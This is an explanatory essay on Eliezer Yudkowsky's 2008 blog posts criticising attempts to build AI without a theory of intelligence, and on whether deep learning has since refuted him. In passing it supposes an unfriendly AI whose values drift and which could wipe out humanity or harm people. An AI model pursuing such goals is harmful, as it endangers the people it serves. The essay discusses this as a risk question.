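# Yudkowsky's 2008 Case Against Building AI Without Understanding Intelligence

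## What was Yudkowsky arguing against in 2008, and what did he want instead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. Between August and December 2008 he published a series of blog posts criticizing the hope, which he saw in many parts of the field, of building a machine as intelligent as a person without first working out how intelligence works. Some people expected such a machine to come from large neural networks, others from simulated evolution, a copied brain or the sheer size of the Internet. Yudkowsky argued that people who could not explain intelligence had no good reason to expect any of these designs to succeed, and that if one did succeed, nobody could rely on it to be good for people.

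Yudkowsky was self-taught and worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit he had helped found in 2000. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act across the full range of tasks people can handle. The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had launched it in November 2006 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to a notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). Two years later it drew over a quarter of a million page views a month, according to Yudkowsky's *Whither OB* (2008). The blog's focus helps explain the tone of the posts, which are at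 least as much about how AI researchers fool themselves as about engineering.

The matter was urgent for Yudkowsky because of Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay so as it grows more capable. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long 2001 paper, had already separated the question of how to create a mind from the question of whether that mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", but at that time he thought of Friendliness as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he changed his mind. He had come to see intelligence as one kind of "optimization process", meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule for scoring the outcomes. The same machinery with a different scoring rule would steer toward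 different outcomes, so cleverness alone does not make an AI kind. When he looked again at a goal system he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into generic tools such as computers with no programs to run. One commenter objected that plenty of minds do not maximise a fixed score. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't, but kept the general point.

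The earliest of the relevant posts is *Dreams of AI Design*, from 26 August 2008. In *Selling Nonapples*, on 13 November, Yudkowsky criticised researchers who define their method by what it rejects. On 18 November he published *Failure By Analogy* and its sequel, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, which argue against expecting a machine to think because it resembles a brain or because its makers describe it in attractive words. The archive site GreaterWrong (2008) lists more than thirty posts by him for that November. By then he and Hanson had begun a public debate over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which summarises the whole case in a few pages, appeared on 7 December, in the middle of that debate, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later reprinted it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

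### AI as it stood in 2008

For decades the main line of research had been symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), in which people write facts and logical rules by hand. Given that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, for example, the program deduces that Socrates is mortal. Such systems were useful in narrow fields but coped badly with anything their programmers had not foreseen. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, explained in *Logical vs. Analogical* that a rule that looks general in a toy problem may run into more and more exceptions as the problem widens. After several rounds of broken promises, most of the people who had once expected symbolic AI to produce general intelligence were disappointed.

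The symbolic school's old rival was connectionism, which seeks intelligence in networks of simple units. According to a column in the online magazine of the AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, the symbolic school thinks intelligence rests on knowledge, while connectionists think it rests on associations learned from data. Minsky thought neither approach was adequate alone, and wrote that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well".

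A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Suppose the job is to read a handwritten digit. The program turns the image into a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results, puts the sum through a simple curve and passes the answer on. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the most active one gives the network's guess. At the start the weights are random and the guesses are worthless. So the programmer supplies thousands of images with the right answers attached. For each image the program measures the error, E, and then works backwards through the layers to find how much a tiny change in each weight, w, would change E. Researchers call this calculation backpropagation.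 The program then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. If training goes well, the network can read digits that were not among its examples, although nobody chose its weights or can easily say what a given weight is for.

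In 2008 these networks were mostly small, often only three layers deep, and they did narrow jobs such as reading the digits on cheques. Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics of backpropagation and granted that it worked well on a wide range of problems. He objected to people who still promoted neural networks as a revolution after about thirty years in which they had not produced general intelligence.

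The rising approach was statistical learning, in which researchers use probability theory to find regularities in data and can usually state what kind of regularity a method assumes. Yudkowsky's favourite example, in *Selling Nonapples*, was Stanley, the driverless car with which Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race run by the US military research agency DARPA. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Thrun credited the win to combining uncertain readings from many sensors by expressing them all as probabilities. Thrun had also built a programming language around this idea and used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines of code. The robot could navigate corridors with under two hours of training. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the work of Rodney Brooks, whose robots acted by reflex, with no central model or plan. Brooks's followers hoped that intelligence would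 come from emergence, in which a whole system shows behaviour that none of its parts shows alone.

In a comment on "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", one reader complained that working researchers had outgrown most of these ideas years before, and that Yudkowsky should engage with the best current work. Yudkowsky largely agreed about mainstream researchers, but said his target was the much smaller set of projects that aimed at "true AI", where people still believed that mysterious algorithms could work.

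### Five ways to avoid the problem

In that post Yudkowsky listed five proposals for building a true AI, which he had heard from professionals and from the general public.

One plan Yudkowsky argued against was to match the brain's computing power. It involved estimating how many operations a human brain performs each second, raising the money for a supercomputer that does as many, and running the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. In *Failure By Analogy* he used a figure of 10^17 operations a second, and asked how anyone could derive that number, or say what it was supposed to achieve, without referring to humans.

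Another idea was to wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it. Yudkowsky said this came up in half of his interviews.

A third plan, from the symbolic tradition, was to load a computer with an enormous number of common-sense facts and let it reason about them. The best-known attempt was Cyc, a long-running project to write these facts down by hand. Hanson argued in the debate that AI would not happen "without a whole lot of content", and that researchers neglected sharing content because they preferred writing papers to making real systems. Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, not already knowing them.

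The two remaining proposals copy something that has already worked. In whole brain emulation, or uploading, researchers scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer. Hanson thought this a likely route and preferred it. In evolutionary search, a programmer scores many candidate programs on some task, discards the poor ones, makes new candidates by randomly changing the survivors or splicing two of them together, and repeats the process. The method is attractive because the programmer has to recognise a good result but need not know how to design one, and natural selection produced the human brain without a designer's knowledge.

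Yudkowsky's verdict on the list was less sweeping than his tone suggests. He described all five items as ways of making yourself believe that you can build an AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works, but added that the belief "is not necessarily false". Brain emulation and evolution, he wrote, "if pursued long enough and with enough resources, will eventually work", though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. When a reader pointed out that splicing candidates together makes the search much faster than random mutation alone, by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length, Yudkowsky said that he had based his rough estimate of the computer's size on how long evolution had taken on Earth, not on a calculation.

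He made no such concession for the plan to combine brain-sized computing power with neural networks, which matters a good deal when judging his argument today.

### A theory first, and goals that follow from it

What Yudkowsky wanted was for researchers to solve the problem they were avoiding. They should find an explicit theory of intelligence, then derive from it both a design and the reasons why the design would work. "Artificial Intelligence is fundamentally about reducing the mental to the non-mental," he wrote in *Dreams of AI Design*, and he gave examples of what he would accept. People can talk for ever about evidence as something that "justifies" a belief, and a programmer can do nothing with such talk. Bayes's theorem is different:

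P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E, based on how probable E would be if H were true and how probable H and E were beforehand. A machine can calculate that. Yudkowsky thought as highly of Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities as of the theorem, because Pearl's work lets a program reason about causes. For example, someone whose burglar alarm goes off suspects a burglar but drops the suspicion after hearing of a small earthquake, and Pearl's mathematics explains why. In chess, the equivalent advance was the search tree, in which the program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's best replies.

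In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, Yudkowsky said he wanted to know the laws governing the AI's reasoning but did not expect to know its future discoveries. He did not claim to have the theory, but said he had learned a great deal about intelligence, enough to know what would happen if he tried to build an AI while gaps remained.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals to come out of the same work. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, the default outcome is an unfriendly AI built by researchers with "shallow insights". It rewrites itself haphazardly and lets its values drift until it is clever enough to lock them in. Yudkowsky instead wanted an AI that could change itself a billion times in a row with a guarantee, at every step, that its values survived. It would work out what humanity's values would settle into after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support among them.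 He did not want programmers to write in their own opinions or an instruction such as "make people happy". Hanson summarized the proposal as a "theoretically clean AI architecture allowing near-provably predictable values".

The plan was very demanding, and some people well placed to judge it thought someone else would build a powerful AGI first. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who attempted it without a concrete design would miss important things. "'Do the right thing' is not a module," Yudkowsky replied, "it is the AI." He argued that solving Friendliness could not be separated from building the AGI.

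### Two claims, two tests

Yudkowsky ran his two arguments together so often that readers can easily mistake them for one. They are separate in the conversation that opens "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". A man tells him that intelligence is too difficult to understand, so people must find a way to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that this would work. He answers that "even if you could do that", nobody could predict a good outcome from it, and that for all the man knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans.

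Yudkowsky argued that without understanding how intelligence works, nobody has good grounds to expect a design to produce it. Strictly, this is a claim about what people are justified in believing, so a lucky success would not refute it. But he sometimes made a much stronger claim. "If I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't," he wrote in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, less than three weeks before he conceded that evolution and brain emulation would work in the end. Members of LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009, later reread the post in a thread titled *Seq Rerun Failure By Affective Analogy*. One of them pointed out that finishing a proof does not change the design, and suggested that the slogan could mean at most that an unproven design has a negligible chance of working. That is a prediction, so an unproven design that worked would be evidence against it.

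Yudkowsky's claim about safety is that if such a design did succeed, nobody could rely on it to be good for people. He set a stricter standard for Friendliness than for ability. He asked designers to know that an AI's design would work, but for its Friendliness he told them to ask whether they were "forced to believe" in it, with no room left for reality to turn out otherwise. A powerful AI that its own makers do not understand would be evidence against his stronger statements about what can work, but it would also be the kind of machine his claim about safety describes.

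## Why did he think nobody could design an AI without understanding intelligence?

Aristotle believed that the brain cooled the blood, and that humans were calmer and more contemplative because their brains were larger. In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky turned this into a proposal to make a computer more contemplative by cooling it down a lot. The proposal is silly, but it has the form of an explanation because it links a physical cause to a mental effect. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can use this link to predict what a contemplative thing will do next. People can only predict that by imagining being contemplative, which means using their own brains as the model without knowing how they work, and a programmer can't put such a model into a machine.

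He then made the same complaint about a claim his readers were more likely to believe, that contemplation emerges from a network of many neurons, none of them contemplative. This may be true, but the claim reads just as well with "jealousy" or "a talent for chess" in place of contemplation, so it gives an engineer no reason to expect any of these from a particular network. Yudkowsky called this a fake reduction, meaning that someone names a cause of a mental ability without saying how the cause produces it.

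### What a real reduction does

Minimax search in chess is a simple example of a non-circular explanation. Defining a good move as one likely to win, and a move likely to win as a prudent one, is circular and doesn't tell a programmer how to find such a move. Minimax gives a procedure for finding one. Suppose the program can make move A, which lets the opponent choose between a position worth 9 points to the program and one worth −5, or move B, which lets the opponent choose between 2 and 1. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the position that is worst for the program. That makes A worth −5 and B worth 1, so it plays B. No step depends on anyone's feeling for a good move, except perhaps the scoring, and in a short enough game the scores are just wins and losses.

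Judea Pearl did something similar for a harder piece of common sense, the burglar alarm that rings on the day of an earthquake. Yudkowsky told the story without numbers, but there is a standard textbook version that has them. The chance of a burglary is 0.001 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.002. The chance that the alarm rings depends on which of them has happened:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
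| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| No burglary | 0.29 | 0.001 |

There are two ways to end up with a ringing alarm, with a burglar and without one:

P(burglary and alarm) = 0.001 × (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94) ≈ 0.00094

P(no burglary and alarm) = 0.999 × (0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00158

So once the alarm has rung, the chance of a burglary is 0.00094 / (0.00094 + 0.00158), or about 37%. When the owner learns of the earthquake, only the earthquake column still matters:

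P(burglary, given alarm and earthquake) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.29) ≈ 0.003

That is about 0.3%. A burglary becomes less likely because the earthquake already explains the alarm, even though earthquakes don't scare off burglars and the alarm is still ringing.

With Pearl's theory, a programmer can work out exactly when one fact bears on another in this way. Its central idea is conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent if, once some other fact is known, neither gives any further information about the other. For instance, an owner who can already hear the burglar alarm learns nothing more about burglars when a neighbour phones to say it is ringing. Conditional independence also keeps the arithmetic manageable. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion entries, but if each fact has at most five direct causes, 960 numbers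 are enough.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that these pieces were not enough to make a mind. He wrote that Bayes's theorem was "only the first step", because it takes the hypothesis and the evidence as given and does not explain where hypotheses come from.

A commenter on "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" applied the same argument to consciousness, asking whether researchers trying to build AI without understanding consciousness should stop and solve that first. Yudkowsky answered that the complaint would be legitimate against someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. The commenter replied that nobody understood either consciousness or intelligence, and that every known case of intelligence also came with consciousness. The worry is fair, because the argument requires some way of telling which mysteries a builder has to solve first and which can wait.

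### Flapping wings

Besides appealing to "emergence", people who expected a large neural network to think usually argued that the brain is a network of simple units, and the brain thinks. In *Failure By Analogy* Yudkowsky compared this to the reasoning of early inventors who made their flying machines flap because birds flap. He tested such reasoning by asking how shocked anyone would have a right to be if the prediction failed. Astronomers could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars next summer, because a precise and well-confirmed theory predicts that it will be somewhere else. Someone who argues that house prices won't fall next year because they haven't fallen for twenty years would have no right to be shocked if they did. House prices were already falling when the essay appeared in November 2008.

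He thought the neural networks of the day resembled brains mostly in "the spiderwebby look". An earthworm's brain has neurons too, so having neurons was no reason to expect a program to resemble a human brain. Neurons also might not be the important part. Evolution had only cells to build with, and the brain may work well because so much selection went into its design. The Wright brothers studied birds, but they based their calculations on air and lift, and their aeroplane would have flown just as well if birds had never existed.

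Hanson asked whether this came down to "prefer better analogies". He wrote that the more fundamental the features two things share, the more likely they are to share others, and that when trying to infer something, it would be foolish not to look for analogies and also foolish to expect too much from them. Other commenters defended analogy as a source of guesses. Yudkowsky had allowed this in mathematics, where a mathematician can go back and prove what the analogy suggested. One reader thought it was reasonable outside mathematics too, and that flapping wings were a good thing to try as long as the inventor knew it was a guess.

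The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky agreed that if two processes are nearly identical inside, results about one carry over to the other almost as a proof, and in *Failure By Affective Analogy* he granted that flapping wings had been "worth trying once". He objected to continuing after repeated failures. But a failure counts against an idea only if the idea got a fair test. The networks of 2008 were many orders of magnitude smaller than a human brain, so their failure to think was weak evidence about what a brain-sized network would do.

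*Failure By Affective Analogy* also argues that people drew hope for fashionable AI from the pleasant words used to describe it, such as bottom-up, distributed, flexible and creative. They said that neural networks were decentralized like democracies, or emergent like capitalism, and treated the good feeling as a reason for hope. Yudkowsky's remedy was calibration, meaning that stated confidence should match how often one turns out to be right. A researcher whose evidence is good enough to be right six times in ten should state 60% confidence, not 90%.

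That is hard to disagree with, but it supports less than he wanted, because calibration rules out overconfidence and still allows gambling. He told designers, "Don't guess. Know," though he admitted that nobody can be sure a search will succeed before running it. A researcher who gives an unexplained design one chance in fifty of working has made no false promise, and a funder who can pay for many such attempts may even be right to do so.

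### Apples and nonapples

In *Selling Nonapples*, Yudkowsky imagined a man whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire. The man announces the dawn of the nonwood era and hardly hears when someone asks which nonwood material he has in mind. Unlike choosing wood, choosing nonwood settles almost nothing about the wagon, since iron and water are both nonwood.

His example was Rodney Brooks's "subsumption architecture", in which many small modules run side by side, each reacting to its own signals. One of Brooks's insect-like robots lifts its leg higher when the leg hits an obstacle, without representing the obstacle. Yudkowsky pointed out that the architecture's selling points were nearly all negatives: not serial, not synchronous, not centralized, no planning. Each of these gives the programmer more freedom and therefore more work, because the programmer has to make all the modules, and the messages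 passing between them, work together so that the robot walks.

He contrasted this with CES, the robot language that Sebastian Thrun had built on top of the ordinary programming language C++. *A Framework for Programming Embedded Systems* (Thrun, 1998) describes the two features he added, support for computing with uncertain information and for writing programs by teaching them. Besides writing the 137-line mail robot program, Thrun used 52 lines to redo a 5,000-line program that worked out a robot's position. He reported that comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code. According to Yudkowsky, CES made this possible by narrowing the programmer's choices, whereas subsumption had widened them.

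CES, however, let a programmer leave a gap in the code, supply training examples and have gradient descent fill the gap. Neural networks are trained the same way, and the programmer did not need to know what function would result. One commenter also noted that Thrun's driverless-car team had relied heavily on learning from labelled examples. So Yudkowsky's own example of good engineering included parts that nobody had designed. He could have replied that Thrun understood everything around the gap, including what the missing function was for and what sort of pattern the training could find. That standard is sensible but lower than understanding the function itself, and Yudkowsky did not say how much of a program the gap could take up.

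A comment from a reader called Shane also cast doubt on his claim that subsumption was "nearly impossible to program". Shane had once asked about it when talking to a robotics researcher who had run the German team that won the robot soccer world cup. The researcher told him that people liked subsumption because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that as far as he knew all the top teams used it. This is a single second-hand report, but Yudkowsky said in response that his view was now unstable until more evidence came in. He suggested that the approach might work for a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by Brooks's company, but not for a car. Brooks says that subsumption led directly to the Roomba, and that with over 30 million sold, the Roomba is the most produced robot ever.

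Another reader doubted that Brooks had chosen his method by rejecting planning. The reader argued that Brooks had copied living animals, the only proof anyone had that intelligence was possible, and that copying animals was a much more specific goal than "no planning".

A commenter writing as Yvain gave the best general defence of nonapples. Yvain argued that if one small region of the possibilities looks very attractive but is useless, telling people to avoid it rules out little, yet may save them from spending their whole lives there. Similarly, someone who is stuck in a ditch and has a mile to walk may use most of their effort climbing the ten metres up to the road. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, at least where the bad idea is specific enough for people to drop it. If Yvain was right, the connectionists' rejection of hand-written rules could have been real progress even before they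 knew what to put in their place.

### How slow is evolution?

One of Brooks's defenders argued that natural evolution had also built intelligence by combining simple local systems, so it made sense to follow its example. Yudkowsky replied, using his name for evolution, "Do not copy the Blind Idiot God, for it lives much longer than you." He accepted that evolutionary search would eventually produce intelligence, but he thought it hopelessly slow.

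Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, had tried to quantify this. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has picked one in eight. That takes three halvings, so it supplies three bits of information. He estimated that selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool. He then argued that removing one harmful mutation takes one death, and that, given the rate of copying errors in DNA, selection could maintain only about 100 million letters of the genome, or 25 megabytes.

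Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his calculation, but it did not give the result he expected. Animals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so a single death can remove several at once. He added a note advising people not to cite the calculation, though he still thought that roughly one bit per generation fitted the observed history of life.

The physicist David MacKay had already published a model in which sex makes evolution far faster. Each individual has a genome of G sites, each site is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If the genomes start out random, the number of good sites follows a bell curve with an average of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. For 100 million sites,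 that is a gain of about 4,000 good sites in one generation, the same order of magnitude as √G, which is 10,000. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes together and restores much of the spread, so selection can raise the average again. Without mating, the spread has to come from new mutations. Because most mutations in a fit genome are harmful, the gain drops to about one good site, or one bit, per generation.

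When commenters raised this with Yudkowsky in 2008, he replied that the number of good sites in a genome is not the same as the information gained in the frequencies of genes across the population. He said he had marked the problem as "pending" and still had to reconcile MacKay with earlier work that supported the one-bit limit. The distinction is valid, and the first generation of MacKay's model stays within the limit. Each site goes from 50% good to about 50.004% good, which adds up to less than half a bit over 100 million sites. But if the population is large enough, nearly every site becomes good within a few tens of thousands of generations. By then selection has turned 100 million even chances into near certainties, which averages thousands of bits per generation by either measure and far exceeds the limit.

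A better objection is that MacKay's model is unrealistic. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of about one bit that he derived in 1995, and calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that does not require fitness to be additive. Under this bound, the maximum information gained per generation grows with the size of the population and with the variation in fitness. Selection gains the most information for a given variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each site. Strong selection, which spreads a mutation through the population quickly, gains much less. Hledík and colleagues say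 that this is why older models that left out chance, including Worden's, gave much stricter limits. The result doesn't show that real species evolve as fast as the bound allows, but it does mean that one bit per generation is not a law of nature.

Worden's point about products may matter more than any of the formulas to someone trying to evolve a computer program, since one wrong instruction can break it. The commenter who argued hardest for recombination wrote that genetic algorithms "just aren't as slow as you keep saying," but he did not claim they were the secret to AI.

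### A mass of details

Yudkowsky's advice to find the theory first assumes that a theory of manageable size exists. He illustrated this assumption in a 2007 parable, *Artificial Addition*, about a world where people add numbers by instinct but don't know how they do it. Some of their engineers try to build adding machines by storing each sum as a separate fact. Others want to train neural networks, which are "just like the human brain", so that machines will do arithmetic without their creators understanding how. A reader who knows the rule for addition can see that all these engineers are trying to work around the one idea they are missing.

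He believed the history of science supported his view. Stars, chemistry and life were all once mysterious. Alchemists memorized many facts about what acids do, and presumably thought their subject was just very difficult. All three subjects became easier once scientists worked out what was going on. He argued that people who find intelligence impenetrable are mistaking their own ignorance for a fact about intelligence.

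Another reader, Will Pearson, answered that the universe "doesn't have to be kind and make all problems amenable to insight". He expected insight to play a small part in AI, alongside a lot of tuning of parameters that nobody understood. Someone asked whether he meant that the simplest algorithm for intelligence was too large to fit in human memory.

Hanson agreed that people should not underrate insight, but he argued that "some systems can just be a mass of details", which can be mastered only by learning those details. He added that anyone who expects powerful insights to produce AI has to ask how often such insights come along and how many AI would need, and he did not find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon anyone will find them. That is true, but the parable depends on the answer to both. Addition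 has a rule that fits on a page, but English vocabulary has no such rule, so people who want to speak English have to learn the words.

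## Did deep learning prove him wrong about what would work?

Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks with many layers, and training such networks is called deep learning. Companies train them by gradient descent, first on huge amounts of text and then on tasks whose results a computer or a person can score. Nobody derived these systems from a theory of intelligence, but they now solve famous open problems in mathematics and do software work that would take skilled people days or longer.

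An early example came in May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs and a search keeps the best ones. It found a new way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48. Among methods that can be reused this way on larger matrices, it was the first to need fewer multiplications than Strassen's for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers.

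People still argue about whether such systems amount to AGI. But Yudkowsky wrote that if he didn't know his AI design would work, it wouldn't. That is now very hard to defend as a general rule about building capable machines.

### What he said about neural networks

Yudkowsky's readers still disagree about whether he predicted that neural networks would fail. Much of the dispute concerns "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a post from 17 November 2008, according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*. In it, Yudkowsky argued that the idea of a great contest between symbolic AI and neural networks was a marketing success, that these were just two designs among many, and that the failure of one was no evidence for the other.

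He illustrated this with the history of the Perceptron, a 1957 network with no middle layer that answered yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. It could not learn to say yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the four possible cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two "yes" cases sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the two "no" cases. A network with a middle layer can separate them. One middle unit switches on when at least one input is on, another when both are, and the output is the first minus the second. Nobody knew how to train a middle layer until backpropagation, which by Yudkowsky's count came seventeen years after the Perceptron. He found the idea so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed it had taken a couple of hours to find.

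His critics read the post as contemptuous of the whole approach, especially where he complains about the thirty-year-old "revolution". In another post he imagined someone building a huge network in the brain's image and waiting for intelligence to emerge, then wrote, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" He also wrote "I'm no fan of neurons" in reply to a commenter signing as Marvin Minsky, who had said that a network without loops could not tell one connected shape from two unless it had about as many layers as the picture had points. One defender thinks this context makes the remark narrower than it looks. But Yudkowsky added that his opinion might be clearer from other posts, so he was probably describing a general attitude.

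His defenders say that he attacked a bad argument for neural networks and never denied that they could work. He wrote that the thirty years of failure did not support any particular conclusion. He also said that symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon, but he did not say this about neural networks. The defenders' best evidence is a paper about global risks that he published the same year. In it he described a "nightmare scenario" in which powerful, mature AI techniques combine to produce an AI that is not Friendly, and he named neural networks among the techniques that worried him. He would have had little reason to worry about them if he had been certain they would never work.

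The defenders are right on the narrow question of what he ruled out. They also say that his main mistake was about timing, and that nearly everyone shared it, because in 2008 the best that enthusiasts could show was a program that won contests at reading handwritten digits. This understates his mistake. He had conceded that evolution and brain emulation would eventually work, but he did not concede this about neural networks. He also expected a deep theory to be necessary in practice, and the arrival of capable networks before the theory contradicts that expectation as well as his timing.

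Some defenders suggest that Yudkowsky might have seen the potential of neural networks and hidden his view because he thought them dangerous. His critics answer that he could have said nothing, or published a coded prediction to reveal later, and that mocking the field's enthusiasts would be odd if he secretly agreed with them. Nothing in the posts supports the defenders' suggestion.

One critic also found a weakness in his favourite comparison, with flight. Yudkowsky had said that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of lift. But the Montgolfier brothers saw fabric rise over a fire and built a balloon that flew, although they wrongly believed that the smoke was lifting it. They had plenty of observations and could keep testing. Deep learning developed more like this than like the Wright brothers' work.

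Hanson did no better on this point. During the 2008 debate, he dismissed the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy". But much of the content he thought an AI would need was in ordinary text, and networks could learn it without anyone writing it out as facts and rules.

### What he said once they worked

By 2021 the best-known neural network was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of a text. In a dialogue that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's abilities counted against his views. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction. But he did not believe that enlarging GPT to 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and training it on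 10^13 samples would be enough to get human-equivalent performance. Asked whether he had made predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI could do before AGI, he answered, "not especially that come to mind".

Ngo pressed him to say what would change his mind, and asked about later versions of GPT that could hold their own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether they would be making good points that no professor had made before or repeating points from the Internet. If they were repeating, he said, the skill would have nothing to do with the ability to do science. He suspected that gradient descent without much general intelligence would reach its limit below the level of a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction.

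AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices was new to mathematicians, which is the kind of novelty Yudkowsky was asking for. But it doesn't directly refute what he said about enlarging GPT, because AlphaEvolve added a search to its language models. The systems of 2026 also differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers have added much more training by trial and reward, and the models can work through a problem at length before answering. Yudkowsky had half foreseen this. When Ngo pointed out that it was hard to make a trained network use more computing power while it was running, he replied that such designs would likely need improving, and that the improved versions would plausibly come before general intelligence. From 2024 onwards, companies sold models that could use more computing power while running.

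In 2023, on episode *#368* of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Yudkowsky recalled having said that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI. A transformer is the network design behind GPT, and it repeatedly updates its representation of each word using the words around it. "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us," he said, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He was admitting a mistake about one line of deep learning, but people on both sides have quoted him as if the admission settled what he meant in 2008.

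He still had doubts about how far the approach would go. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to another of his interviews from that year, describes him as thinking that current methods were too unreliable to contribute much to the economy, although heavy investment might lead by chance to something that did work. In his TED talk, also in 2023, his "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Because that range included zero, he was no longer predicting that the existing method would fall short.

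The AI policy researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's forecasts because of mistakes like these. One of his examples was Yudkowsky's prediction that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel also quoted Yudkowsky, at about 20, expecting nanotechnology to arrive "no later than 2010" and to cause human extinction by default. The AGI prediction is the most relevant here because it concerned the theory-first approach. Yudkowsky had written long papers on how to design a general intelligence, and Garfinkel pointed out that about fifteen years later nobody seemed to have built anything significant on them.

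One reply was that deep learning looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than Hanson's. A few dozen lines of code describe a general architecture, a small change to those lines can make a large difference, and one kind of network has taken over whole fields that used to have their own specialised programs. Hanson had expected many separate modules full of expert knowledge. Garfinkel agreed that deep learning counted against Hanson too, but still thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content was closer to the truth than the idea of a small team with "deep new insights" in a basement.

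Another reply was that people who open up a new subject are bound to have mixed records, since the cautious ones make no big claims to check. That is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but a much weaker one to trust his confidence in them. Garfinkel later conceded that he had picked the examples that came to mind and had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

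### Searching, imitating and copying

Today's leading models were trained by gradient descent, not evolutionary search, although AlphaEvolve uses a form of evolutionary search on programs that such models write. In both methods, the programmer supplies a score and the process finds a design that nobody has to understand. But evolutionary search has to test variants to find out which score well, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust the model to improve its score.

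To find out by trial how each weight affects the error in a network with a billion weights, a programmer would have to nudge one weight, run the network, put the weight back and repeat this a billion times. Backpropagation calculates all billion slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs. It works only if the error changes smoothly as the weights change, which is true of these networks but not of ordinary computer code.

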